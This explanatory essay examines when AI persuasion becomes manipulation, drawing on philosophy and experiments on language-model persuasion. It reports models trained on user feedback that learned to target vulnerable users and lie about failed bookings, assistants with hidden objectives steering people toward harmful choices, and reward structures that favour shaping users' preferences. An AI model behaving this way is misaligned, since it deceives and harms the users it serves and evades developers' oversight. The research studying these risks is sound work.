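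Automated A/B testing can lead to manipulation that nobody intended. The software shows visitors different versions of a web page, then adopts whichever sells more. Klenk (2024) observes in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that a shop owner who switches this on may want only an effective page, yet the winning version may contain a standard manipulative design. The owner didn't intend to trick anyone, but didn't care how the page achieved its effect.

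Designers can also be careless after a product's release. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues compare chatbot companies with novelists and makers of video games. A chatbot company has less control over each sentence than a novelist does, but it chooses the chatbot's initial personality, limits what it may discuss, monitors use and, unlike a novelist, can change the product after release. Voinea and colleagues conclude that such companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't control every output.

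Their argument is about responsibility for harm, not the definition of manipulation, but it makes it harder for the streaming company to plead ignorance. If the company's records show customers repeatedly mentioning the lost jobs as they change their minds about cancelling, and it still leaves the guilt reply in place, it is choosing to do so.

The designer view has a problem when two companies' assistants give the same reply, but one company took every reasonable precaution and the other was careless. On this view, only the careless company's assistant manipulates. That seems right as a judgment about whom to blame, but wrong as a description of what happened to the two customers.

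### Klenk's account: influence without care for reasons

In 2021 the philosopher Michael Klenk proposed a definition of manipulation that requires an aim but no ill will. It has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether this method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

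A manipulator can still plan the influence carefully. Iago plans his in detail, but he would have used anything that worked, whether or not it showed Othello a reason. Klenk later preferred the word "indifference" because "carelessness" can suggest laziness.

On this account, someone can care whether the other person has good reasons and still manipulate them. Parents may know that their child has good reasons to go to bed, yet choose a method only because it gets the child upstairs. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though often of a permissible kind.

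Klenk's 2024 paper applies the account to machines by letting functions stand in for aims. A "watch next video" button might have the function of keeping people on a site. If its function isn't to reveal reasons for watching the video, it is manipulative, whatever anyone intended. The streaming assistant's guilt reply fits this description. Training made the reply common because the reply reduced cancellations, and would have done so whether or not it told customers anything relevant.

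The definition may be too broad, since most sellers choose methods that sell. Klenk accepts that it is broad and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. But if that's so, calling the assistant manipulative isn't by itself a criticism.

In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most of them could not comprehend causes. If they can't, all their influence might be manipulative, including a correct answer to a question about train times. Klenk conceded in 2024 that this would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. But if training rewarded an assistant for giving customers the facts that bear on their decision, then the function of its evidence reply is to reveal reasons, whatever the assistant understands.

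Klenk also suggests a test, in which we compare what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. If the two differ, that would be a sign of indifference.

The test and the definition can give different results. Suppose training favoured the evidence reply only because well-informed customers happened to stay. The reply is then manipulative by Klenk's definition, much as a politician who gives voters good arguments for selfish reasons is manipulative on Gorin's account. But an honest adviser would have written the same reply, so it passes the test. The test may be more useful in practice, since outsiders can compare two replies without knowing why training favoured one of them.

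### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues analyse AI manipulation along four dimensions, one of which is intent. They ask what we gain and lose by including each in a definition, but don't settle on a definition themselves.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, which may never arise during training. A system can also produce manipulative text without any such incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative characters in novels. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to explain a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, and designers can change incentives.

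Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation also creates a problem. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random and once produce a covert, harmful message that earns a high reward. It seems wrong to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness and, like Susser and colleagues, they classify open influence as persuasion or coercion. The guilt trip that made Janice cancel her holiday is also evidence against this view, because it was open.

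It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. The subscriber who gets the affectionate reply knows she is talking to a company's AI system, but she may not know that training favoured affectionate replies because they reduce cancellations. Asking her might not settle the matter, since users can be mistaken about how a system works and a question about manipulation may prompt them to say yes.

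To decide whether an influence was harmful, we have to compare the person's situation with some alternative. If we compare her with her earlier self and treat every significant change as harm, then learning something counts as harm. If we compare her with how she would have changed without the system, we have to decide whether she would have had no adviser, a human one or a competitor's assistant. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. This relies less on outsiders' values, but a company may not want to act on the answers.

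### How training rewards influence that nobody planned

Suppose a chatbot talks with a user twice, and the user rates each conversation between 0 and 1. The chatbot can reply honestly both times, or it can spend the first conversation building her attachment to it. She would find that first conversation slightly less helpful, but the attachment would make her rate the second much more highly.

| Approach | First rating | Second rating | Total |
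|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replies | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Building attachment | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If training rewards the total across conversations, it favours building attachment, which earns 1.4, over the honest reply, which earns 1.2. If training rewards each conversation separately, it favours the honest reply in the first conversation, where that reply earns 0.6 and building attachment earns 0.5. Training can therefore favour building attachment without anyone wanting the user to become attached, and the designers may have wanted only satisfied users.

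Many training methods fall between these two and give later rewards less weight. In this example, the attachment approach scores higher as long as the second rating has more than a third of the first rating's weight. At exactly a third, both approaches score 0.8.

Researchers represent such situations with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward. Here, a path runs from the first reply to the user's attachment and then to the second rating. The system can raise its reward by influencing her attachment, so it has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive to do so.

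Rewarding each step separately isn't a complete remedy. An infuriating headline can win a click immediately, and Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to rank angry posts and clickbait lower. Platforms have considered optimising for longer-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, but this gives slower forms of influence more opportunity to develop. The company can also select for long-term influence by repeatedly retraining the chatbot and always releasing the version with the best annual retention, even if each version learned one step at a time.

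Designers could instead penalise all influence on users, or make the system plan as if its outputs couldn't change them. But some systems are useful because they change people. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe about maths.

### When the system can change the reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. The usual mathematics assumes a fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let the reward depend on the person's current preferences, written θ, which the system's actions can change.

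Leaving out everything else about the situation, write R(θ, a) for how good action a is according to preferences θ. In the two conversations, the user starts with preferences θ₁, the chatbot takes action a₁, and this helps determine her later preferences θ₂. A designer could then try to maximise at least three different totals:

- **By her preferences at the time:** R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂)
- **By her original preferences:** R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₁, a₂)
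- **By her final preferences:** R(θ₂, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂)

The table above scores each conversation by her preferences at the time of that conversation. Suppose that, before she became attached, she would have rated the second conversation under the attachment strategy at only 0.3. By her original preferences, building attachment scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If honest replies leave her preferences unchanged, they still score 1.2, which is now the higher total.

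However, original preferences are a poor standard over longer periods. Someone who has come to love opera wouldn't want an assistant to keep judging everything by her earlier tastes. Her final preferences can be an even worse standard, because a system could score well by making her easy to please. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of setting the objective and finds that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious.

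### Experiments on training from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training produces such strategies. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive ways of getting good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which a developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss. Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad replies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

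Some of what these models learned was ordinary lying, such as reporting that a failed booking had succeeded. The experiments are therefore better evidence that feedback can teach targeted manipulation nobody wanted than that it can teach manipulation through true statements.

El and Zou later found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), when they trained competing models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The populist rhetoric is especially relevant here because it can win votes without being false.

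Simulated users may be easier or harder to influence than real ones. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites research by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday conversations about advice. That research does not address whether ordinary training would give an agent such incentives.

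## When is persuasion by an AI system legitimate?

Of the five replies to the subscriber, the evidence reply seems the least objectionable because it gives her relevant facts and leaves the decision to her. If AI systems may influence people at all, presumably they may do it in this way.

### Why giving reasons seems respectful

Medical ethicists have usually held that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people as agents by appealing to their capacity for reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes this summary from the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby. It also cites Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which "no force except that of the better argument" should matter.

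Part of the appeal of giving reasons is that a listener can reject them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) treats persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The subscriber can check her viewing record, and she can ignore next month's programmes if they look dull to her. Guilt is harder to dismiss because it may persist after she notices that it is out of proportion.

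McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, borrows a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if:

- The persuader causes the other person to adopt it.
- The persuader does this only by giving reasons for it.
- The other person adopts it because they recognise some of those reasons.
- The persuader intends all of this.

McKenna assumes that AI systems have no intentions, and therefore treats the company as the persuader and the system as its technology.

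Persuasion that meets these conditions can still end badly. Somebody might accept good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. That is bad luck, and nobody has shown disrespect. But the conditions don't specify which reasons the persuader may leave out or how many to give, and they don't require the persuader to believe the reasons or the listener to want them.

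### True reasons that still seem wrong

Suppose the assistant tells the subscriber about next month's programmes but leaves out that she has opened the service only twice in three months. This counts as rational persuasion, because the assistant has given her only reasons and she may stay because of them, but it is still bad advice.

One-sidedness alone doesn't make persuasion illegitimate. A defence lawyer argues one side, and everybody in court knows that the prosecution will argue the other. Whether a one-sided list of reasons is a problem seems to depend on what the listener takes it to be. Such a list answers the subscriber's question if she asks for the case for staying, but if she asks whether to cancel, she will expect the main considerations on both sides, and omitting the case for leaving suggests that it is weak. On Cohen's account of deception, a reply like that may even communicate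 a falsehood. Every answer leaves something out, so a fairer test than completeness is whether the company left out a fact that it knew would probably change her decision.

The assistant could instead include her viewing record along with forty other true statements about programmes, prices, picture quality and rival services. Hardly anyone would check forty claims. She might keep her plan because of a general impression that it has many advantages, and neither she nor the company could easily tell whether any particular reason had persuaded her.

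The number of reasons can be evidence, as when a friend who knows a lot about films can think of ten reasons to keep one service and none to keep another. But a long list from an assistant favours staying only if the assistant was more likely to produce it when staying was the better choice. If it would have produced forty points either way, the length of the list should not influence the user. She should be influenced only by the individual points, which she doesn't have time to check.

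A third difficulty is that a language model will argue for things it has not concluded are true. McKenna notes that ChatGPT will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, that it is unproblematic, or that it is right. He compares such systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, in the unflattering sense of "arguers for hire". Human persuaders, by contrast, have "skin in the game", because they either believe what they say or have to look as if they do.

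McKenna doubts that this difference is a defect on its own, since having a stake in the outcome also leads people to lie. Accepting a good argument from a chatbot isn't irrational either. Someone who hears sound arguments against taxing the rich and becomes less confident that taxes should rise has responded to evidence.

That seems right for arguments the listener can assess. But many arguments rest on data she has to take on trust, so she has to judge the source. McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI systems less than people. But when a human adviser says "on balance I'd keep it", the listener treats the adviser's judgment as further evidence, and an assistant that would have defended whichever option its operator preferred has no such judgment to offer. It therefore shouldn't present its case as one.

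Finally, the subscriber might say that she has decided to cancel and ask the assistant to go ahead. It replies with accurate, balanced reasons to reconsider. She asks again and gets two more reasons. The decision is hers, and by answering it with arguments the company implies that she hasn't thought it through. McKenna mentions George Tsai and Ryan Davis in connection with the worry that even rational persuasion can be coercive, because an argument's force is hard to separate from that of the person giving it, especially when one party has power over the other. The company has a little power over the subscriber, since she can't leave until the assistant processes her request.

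Reminding a customer once that she would lose a discount seems fine, and most customers would want the reminder. How much more argument is acceptable probably depends on the stakes. A doctor may reasonably argue with a patient who refuses a life-saving operation, even though the choice belongs to the patient. A chatbot that kept bringing up a user's decision not to have children, unasked, would be much harder to excuse.

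### Google DeepMind's definitions

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted a classification that developers could apply to what an AI system writes. They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. They use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist.

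An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The condition about decision-making matters because people constantly rely on mental shortcuts, often sensibly, so influencing them through a shortcut is not always manipulative.

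The approach is "mechanism-based" because it classifies an output by the psychological process it works through. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process, such as failing to respect someone's autonomy, from harm in the outcome, such as lost money. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

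In March 2026 a DeepMind team built an experiment on this work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. They regard the process as always harmful, even when the manipulation fails.

To measure it, they looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
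- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The guilt reply to the subscriber contains one of these cues, but the affectionate reply and the praise for her loyalty don't clearly contain any. An answer with none of these cues could still be one-sided, make forty points, or keep arguing after she has decided. The list covers some recognisable tactics, but a reply without them may still fall short of good advice.

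### The experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their opinion of a policy, say how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or show which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

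About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the other, it also had instructions to use manipulative cues.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. They could sign what they believed was a real petition, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial.

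The following table gives the share of people who switched sides, counting only those who began opposite the side the cards or the model favoured. The shares are calculated from the published results.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The effects were largest in finance. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way, 49% moved at least halfway towards the extreme after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 17% after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 4.76. Actions changed less than opinions. About 62% of participants who talked to the model with manipulative instructions invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.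 In the health studies, neither version of the model had a statistically significant effect on what people did.

The weak results in health may come partly from the model's safety training. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. The health cards, which were made to look like focus-group reviews, were also unusually persuasive. Indian participants' results usually differed from those of British and American participants, but Indian participants were not always easier to influence.

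In the public policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. So the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulative tactics.

One version of the model used more than three times as many cues as the other, but this made little difference to the results. In public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes, and across all three subjects they differed on three of the twelve. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, but they changed their beliefs more in conversations where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model may well turn to guilt when someone is already resisting.

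Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to measure the frequency of manipulation separately from its success. This is reasonable, but we learn less about manipulation from the study than the headline figures suggest. Both versions of the model hid their goal from participants, a failure of transparency that none of the eight cues captures. No group talked to a balanced, open AI adviser, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the hidden goal and how much from discussing a subject with a knowledgeable partner. The AI judge was also 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set with many borderline ones.

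### What makes political conversations persuasive

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion suggest that AI systems persuade people mostly through facts, or at least claims that look like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model tried to move the person towards a set position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random.

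A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation with it. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.6 points. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique political campaigners use in long doorstep conversations, both moved opinion less than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

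Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Personalisation mattered much less. Giving a model information about the listener, such as their initial views, age or party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so these results don't rule out influence that relies on months of intimate conversation.

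Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. The experts could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Points in the table are again on a 100-point scale.

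| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically reliable. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

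The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

This may be because the AI gives people more good reasons in the same time, and they rightly change their minds more. Or people may take a lot of confident detail as a sign that a position is well supported, which is the mistake the subscriber would make with the forty-point list. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they counted claims and measured opinions without testing whether people had weighed what they read. Testing whether thirty relevant claims persuade people more than thirty trivial ones would help.

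### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, another AI system rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combination of features that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would persuade best had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

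The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one simply told to give information. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive. When models are pushed to make many claims, they apparently run out of true ones or make more mistakes.

For political opinions, then, a ban on false statements would probably leave an AI system with much of its persuasive power. Such a ban does more to limit persuasion when the position itself is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were free to lie could either raise or lower belief in the theory. Instructing them to give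 only accurate information made them much worse at raising it.

This is what one would hope, since there are fewer true things to say in favour of a false theory. But on questions like whether to raise a tax or keep a streaming plan, there are plenty of true statements on both sides, and a system can pick the ones that support its case.

### From the laboratory to the world

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took part in both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In December 2026, it reviewed two years of its own research, covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

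Some newer studies measured what people did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes another study in the review, with 14,779 British adults. One conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

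It is less clear whether this happens outside experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the advantage probably doesn't carry over yet. Researchers had recruited the participants, and most people don't choose to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with software. However, participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they needed only two to be paid. When AISI summarised those experiments, it reported little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale. Its later review mentions reports of extremist groups using AI in recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content in many languages.

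However, people already ask chatbots about politics, money and health, so a system that gives one-sided answers doesn't have to win their attention first.

### McKenna's marketplace of arguments

So far the question has been whether a system properly treats the person it is talking to. McKenna worries mainly about the effects of a few companies persuading a great many people, even if nothing is wrong with any single conversation.

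Most disputed questions have good arguments on more than one side. Nobody can think of them all, so people depend on friends, journalists, universities and think tanks to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". It serves people well when it contains a fairly representative sample of the existing arguments, including the central ones on every side.

AI could upset this in two ways that reinforce each other. People need time to devise arguments and get them published, whereas an AI system can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Only a few companies have the money, skills and equipment to build leading models. Those companies could therefore decide which arguments most people come across. McKenna thinks this is a problem even if the companies mean well and promote only conclusions they believe.

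Suppose the makers of every popular assistant sincerely favour nuclear power. When users ask about energy, each assistant offers three sound arguments for it, short enough to check, and says openly that it is arguing for one side. Any single user would find it hard to complain. But after a few years, nearly everyone might know only the case for nuclear power.

When McKenna wrote, studies suggested that AI was roughly as persuasive as people, and McKenna expected human wariness to keep it from becoming much more persuasive. The 2026 experiments count against that expectation, at least for text. But McKenna's argument about the marketplace doesn't depend on it, because the worry there was about quantity, which turns out to be where AI has its advantage.

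One response is that the market is easier to enter than McKenna thinks. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least twelve replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Campaigners with modest budgets could probably do the same.

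This weakens the claim that only the largest companies can build persuasive AI, but it is less helpful for judging whose AI will reach people. A small campaign may have an excellent chatbot that nobody visits, while hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants each week. If the number of users is what matters, the market may stay concentrated however cheap the models become.

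McKenna's comparison with the sophists can also be used to defend AI systems. A system that will argue any side on request gives ordinary people easier access to the opposing case than any library does. Someone who has just heard three arguments for nuclear power can ask for the three best against it. This benefit may be the best answer to McKenna, but it depends on people asking, and on the company letting the system argue both sides equally well.

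Regulators might require assistants to give balanced answers. McKenna doubts that such rules would settle much, because people who disagree about an issue usually disagree about how to present it fairly. For example, a health service might use a chatbot to explain, truthfully and with good arguments, why parents should accept a new vaccine. Parents who think the risks outweigh the benefits would see a government machine arguing for the wrong side, and might well campaign against both the chatbot and the vaccine.

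## Is a nudge from an AI system manipulation?

An assistant that gives only good reasons still has to decide on their order and wording, and both can affect what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein's original definition of a nudge, which Yeung quotes in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), doesn't require that a nudge help people or that they notice it, so calling something a nudge doesn't settle whether it is manipulative.

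### Nudges that inform and nudges that don't

Some nudges only provide information or make it easier to understand, such as a calorie count on a menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even these nudges, which look harmless, can steer people through the selection of information. For example, a nutrition label may lead shoppers to choose food based on health when they would otherwise have considered taste.

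Other nudges work through defaults, order or framing. When American employers began enrolling new staff in retirement plans automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, according to a study cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). Staff could still opt out, and the default gave them no new argument for saving, though some may have taken it as their employer's advice.

Framing means describing the same facts in different words. The streaming subscriber pays $15 a month, which is about 50 cents a day or $180 a year. Since she has opened the service only twice in three months, she is also paying $22.50 a visit. All four figures are correct, but she would probably find some of them better reasons to stay than others.

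### The surgeon's 90%

A surgeon can influence a patient's decision by mentioning a 90% survival rate but not the 10% death rate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* traces this well-known effect to McNeil and colleagues, who reported in 1982 that patients are much more likely to consent when they hear about survival.

The patient has no false belief about the odds, because each figure implies the other. It seems wrong, though, that her decision depends on the wording, which she would herself call irrelevant. Hardly anyone thinks they should have an operation if the surgeon says "90% live" but refuse it if the surgeon says "10% die". A surgeon who picks the wording to get a yes relies on the patient not noticing its effect on her decision.

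But suppose the patient is so frightened that she can think only about dying. Talking about survival may then help her see the odds accurately. On Noggle's early account, manipulation depends on whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade someone's state of mind, so this surgeon doesn't manipulate her. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and this case suggests that the mechanism may not settle the question, since both surgeons use the same one.

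### If some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often reply that the surgeon must give either the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager must likewise put some food at eye level. They conclude that if people can't avoid influencing a choice, they don't manipulate anyone by doing it deliberately.

The encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. A rival for the same job is standing by the door, and Jones bumps him out just as it closes so that the rival will be late. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

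The comparison is imperfect because Jones could have left his bumps to chance, whereas a surgeon who has read the research knows which way each wording will sway a patient. But the example still shows that the purpose of an influence matters. If Jones had used the crush to edge a child away from the closing doors, few people would object. So the surgeon doesn't have to justify using one frame or another, only choosing the one that sells an operation she earns money from. She can weaken the frame's effect by giving both figures and checking that the patient has understood them.

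*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, notes that any AI assistant has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to present. But developers can reduce how much the framing matters. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave seven language models 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They worded each decision both as a chance of success and as the matching chance of failure.

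The wording changed the models' advice in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. In the most common change, a model that was uncertain when it read about success said no when it read about failure. A worried user who asks about the 40% chance of failure may therefore get more discouraging advice than a hopeful one who asks about the 60% chance of success, even though nobody meant to steer either of them. In a smaller test, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut such changes from about 34% to 7%. Much of the effect of framing on a model's advice can therefore be avoided, even though some framing is unavoidable.

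Summaries can also change the frame by accident. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 21.86% of cases, for example by making a favourable product review sound neutral. The models were old and small by current standards, and no readers took part, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's summaries change anyone's mind.

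### Hypernudges

A cafeteria manager arranges one shelf for everybody and may not change it for months. Yeung contrasts a similarly fixed nudge, the speed hump, with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either one. The speed hump stays the same for every vehicle, even ambulances, but when a driver ignores Google Maps, it suggests another route from the car's new position.

Yeung calls this second kind of influence a "hypernudge". The system adjusts what a person sees in response to their behaviour and to trends across all its users. It also sends data back to the company, which can use it elsewhere. A hypernudge may be easiest to understand as a changing series of ordinary nudges, which one algorithm can direct at millions of people at once.

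Yeung was writing about search rankings and news feeds. A conversational assistant can do more, because it summarises the options, ranks them and answers objections. Suppose the streaming assistant tells the subscriber that her plan costs 50 cents a day. She isn't impressed, so next time it lists three new programmes. When she asks about one of them, it opens every later conversation with that programme. Most people wouldn't be bothered by any one of these messages, but together they amount to a search for whatever keeps this particular customer subscribed.

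Adaptation can't be the whole problem, though. Google Maps adapts constantly, but few drivers feel manipulated, because it adapts to get them where they asked to go. The streaming assistant adapts to serve the company's goal, which may not be the subscriber's.

An assistant can also steer people by what it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that prefers to ask about qualities on which a sponsored product does well. Even if the customer answers truthfully, an honest recommendation based on those answers can favour the wrong product, because the assistant never asked about the quality the customer cared about most. Similarly, "Which of next month's programmes appeals to you?" and "How often have you watched lately?" would lead the subscriber towards different decisions. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows how such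 steering could work but doesn't measure how well it works on people.

### An experiment with hidden objectives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant secretly tries to steer people towards a bad choice. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some participants chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful purchase was cheap at first but tied the buyer to a subscription that eventually exceeded their budget.

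Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. Sabour and colleagues treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice. They built three assistants from the same model, GPT-4o, and gave each one the participant's personality scores:

- The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user without bias.
- The second had a hidden objective. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.
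- The third had the same objective and also a list of psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, purchases | Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | Moved towards the good option, purchases | Moved towards the good option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
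| Hidden objective and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. For purchases, its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective, a smaller but still large gap. A move from one harmful option to another also counts as harmful.

Most participants found all three assistants helpful. When asked for their general impressions after the purchase conversations, 13.2% of those who had talked to the second assistant and 28.9% of those who had talked to the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

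Sabour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a hidden objective is enough to sway people without any special tactics, because the second assistant was also told to consider each user's vulnerabilities before replying. No group talked to an assistant that argued openly for the harmful option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hiding the objective from the effect of having one. Some of the influence also involved falsehood, since the third assistant made up information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases.

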